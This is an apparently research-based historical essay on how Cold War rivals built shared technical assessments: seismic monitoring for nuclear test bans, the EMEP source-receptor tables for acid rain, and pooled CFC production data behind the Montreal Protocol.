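Soviet diplomats treated the theory as a hostile act and asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend time and money inventing ways around it. Latter was easy to attack because he had written a book with Teller arguing for more tests. But Hans Bethe, a leading American supporter of a ban, presented the theory with him and defended it. Bethe had strong political reasons to hope the theory was wrong, so his support should have made it much more credible. He later recalled that the Russians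 seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

The theory was partly right, but it mattered much less in practice than it had seemed to in 1959. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 showed that cavities did muffle explosions, but by less than Latter's maximum. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a nuclear shot of just 0.1 kilotons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to dig, even though they were not trying to keep the work secret.

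### The talks of late 1959

Under diplomatic pressure, the Soviet Union sent its seismologists back to Geneva in November 1959 for a meeting called Technical Working Group 2. Fisk and Fedorov again led the main delegations. The Americans had instructions to update the 1958 estimates with the new data. Fedorov came to defend them, and treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text.

The delegations first argued about the instruments. The Soviet experts said that the American seismograph distorted signals and did not meet the 1958 specifications. Fisk replied that no seismograph met them, including any made in the Soviet Union.

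They then argued about which readings to count. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km from an explosion lies a "shadow zone", where a layer deep in the Earth spreads out and weakens the seismic waves. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from this zone, as well as readings from two Californian stations that were far lower than the rest. This made the explosions look bigger and therefore easier to tell from earthquakes. Romney insisted on using all the data, and an American statistician accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers.

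Barth worked through the transcripts and found that these choices led to very different estimates from largely the same explosions:

| | Soviet delegation | American delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of Blanca, a test of about 20 kilotons | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 4.2 | 3.65 |
| Earthquakes a year stronger than a one-kiloton explosion | 3,000 | 25,000 |

The 1958 conference had put the last of these figures at 10,000. A difference of 0.55 in magnitude should make the American earthquake count about three and a half times the Soviet one, which is close to the ratio between the American figure of 25,000 and the 7,400 that the Soviet experts first proposed. The Soviet experts lowered their figure to 3,000 only in their final report.

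The delegations could not write a joint statement, so each attached its own view to a record of the proceedings. Accounts differ on how the argument about cavities ended. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet experts conceded that the theory was valid and doubted only that it would work in practice, while Barth writes that they rejected it as speculation. In Washington, John McCone's *Memorandum From McCone to the AEC General Manager* recorded general indignation at the Soviet scientists' "intemperate conduct" and a decision to publish parts of the transcript to refute them.

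Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He did not find that governments had dictated the science. The American instructions did not tell the delegates to emphasise disagreement, and nothing in the transcripts shows that the Soviet experts disbelieved their own arguments. The scientists had data on so few explosions that a competent seismologist could defend either set of numbers. Unlike Haas's expert communities, the two groups had no common rule for deciding when a reading was too odd to use.

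A formula published in 1981 for one common type of rock at the Nevada test site gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures, though the comparison is rough because they also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. But the Soviet side was much closer to the truth about whether the network would have worked. Romney thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, when the true number is about 7,500. He also told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was approximately zero.

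Neither delegation could have proved this in 1959. Both relied on watching whether the ground first moves up or down, which was a very unreliable method. Seismologists began to find a much better one in about 1963. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake sends far stronger waves along the surface, so seismologists can usually tell the two apart by comparing the two kinds of wave. The 1958 experts were right to think that their network could police a ban, but it could do so because of this later method, which they didn't yet know about.

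### The treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States tried to get round the disagreement by proposing a treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, as well as underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. American experts took that magnitude to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that nobody tested below it for the time being. The governments still disagreed about inspections, but they had never been closer to a single threshold that both could act on.

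The magnitude 4.75 threshold was worse than they realised, because the strength of the signal from an explosion depends on the local rock. That magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in East Kazakhstan. The threshold would therefore have limited Soviet tests to a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones.

On 3 March 1960, Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. They told the Americans that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not believe them, "because they have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the Soviet figure was about right. The disclosure was useful, but it had no effect because the Americans couldn't check it.

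The pause in testing ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest series yet, but the science of detection kept improving. In 1962, American seismologists learned that they had overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes because they had extrapolated from records made in 1932 and 1936. Their estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40. With fewer events that could be mistaken for tests, the United States cut its demand from 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

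Seismology could not close that last gap. Each inspection would have made the Americans a little surer that nobody was cheating, but it would also have reduced Soviet secrecy. The governments were now bargaining over how much uncertainty the Americans would accept and how much secrecy the Soviets would give up. Even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on a number of inspections, a comprehensive ban appeared to lack the votes it needed in the Senate.

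In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Limited Test Ban Treaty does not mention verification, because each side assumed it could monitor the other with its own equipment. The American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press. When it tried to arrange meetings between him and his Soviet counterparts, it was told that they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable.

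The shared assessment had some influence on which tests the treaty banned. The experts of 1958 had found few problems in detecting tests in the air or the oceans, and later disputes did not concern that finding. But the ban did not match detectability exactly, since it included tests in outer space, which an American panel in 1962 had considered hard to detect.

The assessment does much less to explain why the agreement came in 1963. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered a treaty limited to tests in the lower atmosphere and the oceans, which Khrushchev vehemently rejected. In August 1962 the West proposed a draft almost identical to the final treaty, and the Soviet Union rejected that as well. Detecting atmospheric tests did not become much easier over the next eleven months. The Cuban missile crisis took place in that period, and Barth credits it with pushing the two governments towards agreement,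 as do Richards and Zavales. Public alarm about fallout had also grown after the record tests of 1961 and 1962, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the treaty as a significant response to that outcry.

The years after 1963 are even harder to reconcile with the idea that governments were waiting for the scientists. The failed talks had led the American government to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had asked for in 1963, but no comprehensive ban followed. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, about one a week. The American military had backed the 1963 treaty on condition that a large underground programme continue, so doubts about detection had probably never been the only obstacle to a comprehensive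 ban.

### A second attempt

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Governments appointed its members, so it was not independent of the rivals. But it included many countries without nuclear weapons, and neutral Sweden supplied its chairmen. Its task was narrower than that of the experts of 1958. The group was to describe what a network could do and leave governments to decide whether that was good enough for a treaty. Richards and Zavales attribute much of the earlier trouble to making technical experts answer that political question.

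Countries gradually shared more of their data in the group's trials. In 1984 they mainly exchanged brief readings, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was. These readings were a kind of aggregate reporting, so they were hard to check. In a second trial in 1991, participants routinely exchanged the recordings themselves. A third trial began in 1995 and grew into the monitoring system for the comprehensive treaty.

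Foreigners still needed Soviet permission to put instruments near the test site, and the Soviet Union first gave it to a private organisation. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and that July American seismologists began recording near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The council was independent of the American government but favoured a test ban, and the Academy was part of the Soviet state.

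The instruments had no nuclear tests to record at first, because Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in August 1985. Scientists used them to measure how quiet the ground was and how well it carried seismic waves, which helped them estimate how small an explosion they could detect. Moscow had opened the site to seismologists, but when it resumed testing in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their equipment during the tests, which limited what they could learn about its weapons.

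Gorbachev's suspension came almost a year before the seismologists arrived, so their work can't have caused it, but they may have helped preserve the chance it created for a test ban. For nearly thirty years, Western officials had argued that Soviet secrecy made a ban impossible to check. Now American scientists were running seismographs near the principal Soviet test site, which provided evidence of Soviet willingness to allow monitoring as well as data on the local rock. This did not persuade the Reagan administration to join the suspension, and American tests continued.

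The two governments themselves worked together in 1988 to settle an argument about yields. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Washington had accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit. Much of the argument was about the difference between the Soviet and American test sites. A test of 150 kilotons, the largest the treaty allowed, has a magnitude of about 6.1 by the formula that seismologists later published for East Kazakhstan. The Nevada formula gives a yield of about 470 kilotons for the same magnitude. American analysts made some allowance for the difference between the sites, but they disagreed about how much.

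In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield there. The Americans buried a cable near the device and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave an estimate of the yield that didn't depend on distant seismic signals. This was a strong form of verifiable disclosure because each side could measure the other's explosion directly, whereas in 1960 Latter had dismissed a Soviet claim about an explosion he could not examine.

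The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that year. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* offers the experiment as a precedent for AI and says that the experiment facilitated progress on arms control agreements. That seems fair, because the measurements removed a specific technical objection that had stood in the way, though both leaders had already decided to negotiate.

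### The treaty of 1996

Formal negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994, and the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the new monitoring network existed, so the political change again came before the monitoring. But the Group of Scientific Experts had spent nearly two decades designing the network and had a trial version running, which probably helped the negotiators finish in under three years.

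The treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, about as many as Penney proposed in 1958. Fifty primary stations send their data continuously to an international centre, and 120 others supply recordings on request. A government that hosts a primary station therefore can't review its recordings before deciding whether to share them, and other countries' stations would pick up a large explosion in any case. Richards and Zavales expected the 50 primary stations alone to detect significantly smaller events than the designers of 1960 had expected their 170 stations to detect.

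The complete system, which also picks up sound waves and radioactive material, has more than 300 stations and laboratories. Robert Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, writes that it can detect a 0.5-kiloton explosion and detected every test North Korea has declared. He heads the organisation that runs the system, so he is not a neutral source, but the North Korean record is public.

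Good detection has not brought the treaty into force. It still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires from named countries. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty had 179 parties by September 2026. Until it enters into force, nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspection, the issue over which the 1963 talks broke down.

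Countries have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. But in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start tests "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the accusation, and AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) quotes a Russian deputy foreign minister as saying that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. The monitoring network can't fully settle such a dispute, because it may miss an explosion far below 0.5 kilotons. For explosions that small, each government has to rely largely on its own intelligence.

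## Acid rain in Cold War Europe

The secrecy that obstructed a test ban for thirty years also complicated talks on acid rain, but by 1979 the two blocs had found a way around it. Governments in East and West came to accept one set of figures for how much sulphur each country sent to the others, although the Soviet Union refused to disclose where its factories were. Those figures helped bring about a convention on air pollution. They had little influence on the size of the first agreed cut in sulphur emissions, in 1985, but considerably more on the second, in 1994.

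Acid rain comes mainly from burning coal and oil, which releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. These gases turn into acids in the air, then come down in rain or snow or settle as dry deposits, sometimes more than a thousand kilometres away. By the 1970s, Scandinavian lakes were losing their fish.

### Agreeing on the facts

In 1968 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén attributed the growing acidity of Scandinavian rain to sulphur from distant sources. Eleven western countries began a joint study in 1972 under the OECD, the industrialised countries' economic organisation. They surveyed emissions, took samples on the ground and from aircraft, and used wind models to link the emissions to the samples. Di Primio (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime*, reports that the study found an extensive exchange of pollution among all the European countries. Western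 scientists could not fully trace this exchange without data from the East.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), to which both blocs belonged, set up a monitoring programme called EMEP in 1977. EMEP was not a neutral third party. An intergovernmental body supervised it, and national institutes did the work. Two of its three centres were in Norway, which suffered from acid rain and campaigned against it, and the third was in Moscow.

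The Soviet government had two reasons to take part. It wanted a high-level European conference on the environment, which Western governments had been resisting as propaganda, and it needed a subject for one. Soviet geophysicists had also found that the European part of the country received several times as much acid deposition from abroad as it sent west, and they estimated the damage to agriculture at more than $150 million a year. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official, gives this account in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history by people who worked on the convention. In 1978 Norway and the Soviet Union agreed to press for a convention together, with Norway persuading the other Nordic countries and the Soviet Union persuading its allies.

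Britain doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Norway and Sweden replied that several times more sulphur fell on them than they emitted, and at the end of 1978 EMEP's first results supported their claim. Sokolovsky writes that this left the British delegation cornered. The assessment shifted the argument from whether the pollution crossed borders to whose problem it was. France and West Germany then argued that few countries were really interested in the problem, so it was not urgent for Europe as a whole.

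Sokolovsky recalls the Green party attacking the West German government in parliament during these talks, but he is mistaken, because the party won its first seats there in 1983. The sequence he describes is still plausible. In November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which committed them to exchange information and to "endeavour" to limit pollution but set no targets.

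### Who pollutes whom

EMEP's main product was a source-receptor table, which shows how much of each country's pollution lands in every other country. The Norwegian modelling centre built it in four steps:

1. It divided Europe into squares 150 km across and placed each country's yearly emissions in the squares they came from.
2. It used weather records to trace the air arriving at each square back over the previous 96 hours, and did this four times for every day of the year.
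3. It followed each parcel of air forward along its path, adding the sulphur emitted beneath it, converting some of the sulphur dioxide into sulphate, and subtracting whatever fell to the ground.
4. It repeated the sums for each country's emissions separately. The equations are linear, so the separate contributions add up to the total.

The result for three imaginary countries might look like this, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year:

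| Emitted by | Falls in A | Falls in B | Falls in C | Falls elsewhere | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| **B** | 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| **C** | 6 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| **Total** | 57 | 44 | 43 | 36 | 180 |

B is in roughly the position of Norway or Sweden. It receives more than twice what it emits, and even if it emitted nothing, 32 of the 44 units that fall on it would still fall. A produces 50 of the 57 units that fall on it, so it has little to gain from cuts elsewhere. According to the treaty models, this kind of knowledge should make agreement harder. It may have done less harm in 1979 because the convention did not yet require anyone to cut emissions.

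### What Moscow kept back

How much sulphur one country sends to another depends on where its power stations are, since a plant near the border sends more than one far away. Modellers therefore needed a map of each country's emissions as well as the total. The Soviet Union was willing to report its national total, but a map would have shown where its industry was, and that was a military secret. Rothschild (2016) also finds that worries about sharing data with the enemy shaped EMEP.

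Soviet experts offered to have their own centre calculate how much pollution from Soviet sources crossed each section of the country's western border. The centre would hand over these flows in place of the map, along with the national total. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and concluded that results from the eastern and western centres could be compared. The convention then let every country report either emissions by grid square or flows across its borders. Until 1991 the Moscow centre also calculated the flows for the Soviet Union's allies.

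This was aggregate reporting, which outsiders could only partly check. The Moscow centre's model followed plumes outward from their sources, while the Norwegian centre's worked from the places where pollution arrived. The models produced slightly different sulphur budgets for Europe, and EMEP considered both reasonable. This gave some reassurance about the modelling, but it could not show that the secret emissions map behind the Soviet flow figures was accurate.

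Measurements provided a more independent test. Modellers compared calculated sulphur dioxide concentrations for 1978 to 1980 with readings from 40 stations. The measured average was 4.77 micrograms of sulphur per cubic metre of air, and the calculated average was 4.73. The match was looser at individual stations, with a correlation of 0.82, and stations were sparse in eastern and southern Europe. The close averages were therefore weak evidence that any one eastern country's figures were accurate.

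Other governments probably tolerated the arrangement because they lost little by it. If the Soviet study was right, much more pollution was blowing into the Soviet Union than was blowing west out of it, so errors in the Soviet map would not have changed most Western countries' totals by much. The Soviet Union wanted a table that showed it as a victim, which put it in an easier position than a state whose hidden data would show it was at fault.

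Secrecy was only one cause of poor data. Di Primio found that just ten of the 20 European parties to the 1985 protocol had reported sulphur emissions for every year from 1980 to 1993, though the protocol did not require figures for all the early years. Modellers filled gaps by interpolating between known years, extrapolating from them or making their own estimates. When a government provided no map of its emissions, modellers often spread its national total over the grid. UNECE (2002) was still planning to close gaps in national records that went back to the protocols' base years.

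Governments also kept revising old figures, and Eastern European countries revised theirs for 1980 the most. This mattered because 1980 became the baseline for the first agreed cut. If a country reported 100 units for 1980 and 80 for 1993, it had cut emissions by 20%. If it later raised the 1980 figure to 115, the same 80 would count as a cut of about 30%. Di Primio saw no serious reason to suspect deceit and mostly blamed weak infrastructure, but nobody had used EMEP to verify compliance. A senior official told him that the subject could be discussed openly only after the Cold War ended.

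### A flat cut of 30%

In 1983 Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every party reduce its sulphur emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. The 30% figure did not come from the source-receptor table. In Sliggers and Kakebeeke's history, Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, concedes that the scientific basis was poor and recalls that a simple calculation persuaded officials in a single afternoon and evening in Munich in 1984. Existing equipment removed 80 to 95% of the sulphur from a power station's flue gas. Fitting it to every station would lower most countries' emissions by about 30%, and switching fuels would lower them further.

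West Germany opposed a convention in 1978 but later hosted the Munich conference. Its position changed because, from 1982, Germans discovered damage to their own forests, which they called *Waldsterben*, or forest death. News magazines took up the story, and all the political parties responded to the environmental movement. Science contributed, since the magazines drew on years of research into acid deposition, but Jost thinks the research could not have roused the public by itself. Earlier evidence that German sulphur was killing Scandinavian fish had not been enough to make the government act.

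The protocol, adopted in Helsinki in 1985, let governments cut either their emissions or the flows across their borders by 30%. Complying cost the Soviet Union almost nothing extra. It had considered flue-gas equipment for a large power station at Ryazan and rejected it as too expensive, but it was already replacing coal and oil with natural gas for economic reasons. Its existing plans would reduce emissions in the European part of the country by at least 43% by 1993. Britain and some of the Soviet Union's allies refused to sign.

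### Critical loads and RAINS

After those refusals, Soviet experts concluded that identical obligations for every country would not work, and they argued for basing future cuts on critical loads. A critical load is the most pollution that a lake, forest or other ecosystem can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists know. It varies from place to place because some soils, such as chalky ones, neutralise much more acid than others, such as thin soil over granite.

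Negotiators used computer models to turn critical loads into national targets. The most prominent was RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), developed at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries founded IIASA in 1972 to bring together scientists from both blocs. Clark and colleagues class it as an independent body with close ties to policy. RAINS combined emissions forecasts, EMEP's table, maps of critical loads and the cost of cutting emissions in each country. It could search for the cheapest set of cuts that would reduce deposition to a chosen level.

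Suppose that, in the example of the three imaginary countries, B's critical load is 33 and the soils of A and C can absorb everything that falls on them. Deposition in B then has to fall by 11, from 44. Cutting a tonne of sulphur costs $200 in A, $900 in B and $150 in C, but C can cut no more than half its emissions at that price. One-fifth of the emissions from A and C land in B, along with three-fifths of B's own. Reducing deposition in B by one tonne therefore costs $1,000 through cuts in A, $1,500 in B and $750 in C.

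The cheapest plan is for C to halve its emissions, which reduces acid deposition in B by 6 units, and for A to cut its emissions by a quarter, which reduces it by another 5. B makes no cuts, and the total cost is $9.5 million. If all three cut by 25%, B would get the same relief for $11.75 million. Under the cheaper plan, however, C pays $4.5 million to protect B's lakes, twice what it would pay under the equal cut. The model can be used to find the cheapest plan, but negotiators still have to settle who pays.

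Cuts deep enough to keep deposition within critical loads everywhere in Europe looked unattainable, so the negotiators worked from a scenario that would close 60% of the gap between actual deposition and the critical loads. The second sulphur protocol, adopted in Oslo in 1994, gave each country its own emissions ceiling, with deadlines between 2000 and 2010. The assessment shaped this treaty, because without it the negotiators would have had no basis for giving countries such different obligations.

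Patt argues in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics* that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions as the cost-benefit analysis they replaced. Policymakers in a hurry overlooked this, and for a while critical loads seemed more reliable and less dependent on anyone's values. Yet a small change in a critical load could affect who paid. In the example, if B's critical load were 38 instead of 33, C's cut alone would be enough and A would pay nothing. National centres supplied the data for the maps, so a country in B's position had a reason to report that its lakes were fragile.

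Eastern governments had less influence on this science. VanDeveer (1998), in *European Politics with a Scientific Face*, studied states on Europe's political periphery, many of them formerly communist, and found that they did less research on the effects of pollution, were less likely to have institutions connecting the assessments to policy, and gave acid rain lower priority than larger political and economic questions. Their officials did pay attention to the assessments, including agreed critical-loads maps, but mainly as a sign of where the most powerful European states intended to take policy.

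### Why emissions fell

Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 55 million tonnes in 1980 to 15 million in 2004, according to *Twenty-five years of continuous sulphur dioxide emission reduction in Europe* (Vestreng, 2007). In Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book, the contributors give the shared science much of the credit for the treaties, though the book may not be impartial, according to its introduction. How much the treaties contributed to the fall in emissions is a separate question.

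Emissions had already fallen 46% by 1993, before the Oslo protocol existed. Di Primio accepts the political scientist Marc Levy's argument that adopting the 1985 protocol did not cause the large cuts made before it took effect in 1987. Di Primio thinks it more plausible that the protocol influenced Eastern Europe, where most of the reduction came after 1987. But communist rule collapsed there in 1989 and heavy industry shrank with it, which would have lowered emissions even without a treaty. Britain never joined the 1985 protocol but still cut its emissions by 37%.

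The assessments probably had more effect in countries such as West Germany, where they gave the public an explanation and a remedy, but even there people were frightened before the assessments appeared. Soviet emissions fell mainly because of greater use of natural gas. Sokolovsky reports that emissions in European Russia were 50.3% lower in 1993 than in 1980. Before it agreed to any cuts, Moscow had already planned a 43% reduction for the whole European part of the Soviet Union.

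## The ozone layer and the data held by chemical companies

Competing chemical companies held the most important hidden data about the threat to the ozone layer, whereas in the acid rain talks a government had held them. The companies knew things about their products that no scientist or regulator could look up. From the 1970s onwards they disclosed much of this information, first through an accounting firm and later through panels of engineers. Shared assessments probably did more to end production of ozone-depleting chemicals than to reduce Europe's sulphur emissions.

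### What only the producers knew

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in aerosol cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone is. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart there and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide. When chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can then break down more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and harms plants.

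Anyone with the right instruments could measure CFCs in the air. Forecasting was harder because it required knowing how much of the chemicals the companies were making and what their customers used them for.

Regulators also needed to know what substitutes would cost and how soon they would be ready. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have some on the market in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. Nobody outside the company could check this, and DuPont had no easy way to prove that it didn't already have substitutes ready. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected American firms of having them ready in secret.

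### Pooling the production figures

The companies reported their output without showing it to each other. Twenty companies sent questionnaires directly to Alexander Grant & Company, an accounting firm in Washington, for the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982). The firm published combined totals for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most important CFCs, for every year back to 1931. It named the companies but did not give their individual figures. The firm did not compete with any producer, but it worked for the producers' trade association and did not try to verify the answers.

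A total hides a company's output only if enough other companies contribute to it. If there are only two contributors, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. This may be one reason there were no such totals for more specialised gases. One of these gases was CFC-113, a solvent whose output was growing by about 10% a year. In *Tropospheric Trace Gases*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment, Gammon, Wofsy and colleagues had to rely on private estimates from DuPont for this gas.

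DuPont also used the pooled totals to calculate how much gas reached the air each year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981* (1982) lists the main assumptions:

- Gas in aerosol cans escapes about six months after production, and gas in soft foam after about two months.
- Refrigeration equipment holds its gas for about four years, except for household fridges and freezers, which hold it for about 12.
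- Rigid foam loses 10% of its CFC-11 during manufacture and another 4.5% of the original amount in each of the next 20 years.
- A further 1.5% of CFC-11 and 2.5% of CFC-12 leaks out at the factory.

By this method, the world made 310,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1981 and released 264,000. Another 713,000 tonnes was still inside foam and equipment. Even if every factory had closed that year, this stock would still have released almost three years' worth of emissions at the 1981 rate.

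The weakest figures were for countries outside the scheme. The Soviet Union had published its output for 1968 to 1975, when it grew by 18% a year, but published no figures for later years. The companies at first assumed growth of 3% a year after 1975, but in 1982 they switched to 18%. They put Eastern Europe's output at 15% of the Soviet figure and China's at zero, because they had no data for either. For CFC-12 in 1981, the change from 3% to 18% growth adds about 54,000 tonnes, or 12% of the estimated world total, to the estimate for the Soviet bloc.

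Scientists could test all this against measurements of the air. From 1978 the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment measured CFCs several times a day at coastal and island stations in Ireland, Oregon, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. Scientists can calculate how long a gas lasts from the amount released and the amount still in the air. Cunnold, Prinn and colleagues (1986), in *Atmospheric lifetime and annual release estimates for CFCl3 and CF2Cl2*, estimated a lifetime of 74 years for CFC-11 and 111 for CFC-12, with wide margins of error, mainly because the release figures were uncertain. Gammon and colleagues thought it unlikely that anything in the lower atmosphere was removing much CFC-11. If something had been, less of the gas would have reached the ozone layer.

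Cunnold and colleagues also worked backwards from the measurements to estimate each year's emissions to within about 8%, assuming that only sunlight in the stratosphere destroys CFCs. For CFC-11, their results closely matched the companies' figures. For CFC-12, the results suggested that Soviet and East European emissions had stayed roughly constant from 1979 to 1982, whereas growth of 18% a year would have raised production by almost two-thirds. The companies had already stopped publishing a world estimate.

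This check made the pooled figures far more credible than the accountants could. It would have exposed a large collective lie about the most common CFCs, though not a company that understated its output by a few per cent. Understating output might also have backfired, because scientists who used the low figures would have found more gas in the air than they could account for and might have concluded that CFCs lasted even longer than they do.

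### A treaty based on forecasts

Through the 1970s and early 1980s, American, British, European and United Nations bodies each assessed the danger to the ozone layer, so a government that disliked one report could point to another. The US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) concludes that none of these assessments had the worldwide credibility and legitimacy to support an international agreement.

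The 1985 assessment replaced this competition with a single document. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part, according to Cox, Wofsy and colleagues in the opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*. NASA coordinated the work, and the sponsors included two other American agencies, the West German research ministry, the European Commission and two United Nations bodies. The assessors were therefore independent of the companies, though not of governments, and no Soviet scientists were among them.

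In December 1986, the United Nations Environment Programme gave the treaty negotiators its *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986). The main forecasts depended on how fast CFC emissions grew, and the models also allowed for rising levels of other gases. If emissions grew by less than 1.5% a year, the world would lose less than 3% of its ozone over 70 years. If they grew by 3% a year, it would lose 10% over the same period, and the losses would then accelerate. Ozone would take tens to hundreds of years to recover.

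The forecast that applied depended on how fast CFC production grew, and the producers had the best evidence of this. Their pooled figures showed output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rising by 8% in both 1983 and 1984. This could have been a recovery from recession, because output was still well below its 1974 peak. But the companies' data no longer supported the hope that demand had stopped growing.

The National Research Council calls the 1985 assessment essential to breaking ten years of deadlock. It cites Benedick and the political scientist Edward Parson, whose *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is the fullest study of how the ozone assessments affected policy. According to Parson, the assessment mattered more for its authority than for new discoveries, because so many leading scientists took part that no party could easily dismiss its conclusions about continued growth.

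The negotiations began before the assessment was finished. Governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985 and set a timetable for a protocol on CFCs that May, two months before the assessors met to review their drafts. American industry changed its position after the assessment. In September 1986 the main lobby of CFC makers and users dropped its opposition and supported an international limit on growth, and DuPont soon did the same. They changed partly because of the science and partly because they feared being regulated alone again, as in 1978, when the United States banned most CFC aerosols while European competitors kept selling them. The two reasons are hard to separate, though, because a stronger scientific case made new American rules more likely.

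On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also froze consumption of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. The size of the CFC cut was a compromise between the United States, which wanted an eventual cut of about 95%, and the European Community, which wanted much less. Like the 30% cut in sulphur, it was not based on a scientific threshold.

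The Antarctic ozone hole, often credited with prompting the treaty, may well have frightened governments, but they agreed to halve CFCs before anyone had shown that CFCs caused it. British scientists reported the hole in 1985. In its summary, UNEP put the fall in October ozone over Antarctica at about 40% since 1957, but warned that nobody had established the cause and reported no significant trend in total ozone worldwide. NASA was still flying aircraft through the hole to measure its chemistry when the negotiators met in Montreal, and it announced the first results two weeks after they signed.

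### DuPont changes its mind

In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. The promise resembled an agreed trigger for action, except that DuPont alone would decide when the evidence was good enough. Three American senators called on the company to keep its promise in early 1988. On 4 March its chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused, saying that the science did not justify dramatic reductions.

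Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had convened, announced the results of its recheck of ground station and satellite records. It found that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986 over a band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of Europe and the United States. The losses were largest in winter, which helps explain why analysts who looked for one trend across the whole year had missed them. The panel also concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

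On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, aiming to do so by the end of the century. Of the historical cases, this one comes closest to showing that an assessment changed a rival's decision. DuPont's factories, customers and patents had changed little in the 20 days since 4 March. The panel had replaced a forecast, which a company could blame on a poor model, with a measured loss of ozone over the places where its customers lived. This also made DuPont's 1975 promise much harder to explain away. DuPont had less to lose by then because the protocol already required it to give up half of its market, but this was also true on 4 March.

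Governments tightened the treaty quickly after that:

| Date | What assessors had reported by then | What the rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Serious losses if CFC emissions kept growing; a hole over Antarctica of unknown cause | Agreed in Montreal to halve CFCs |
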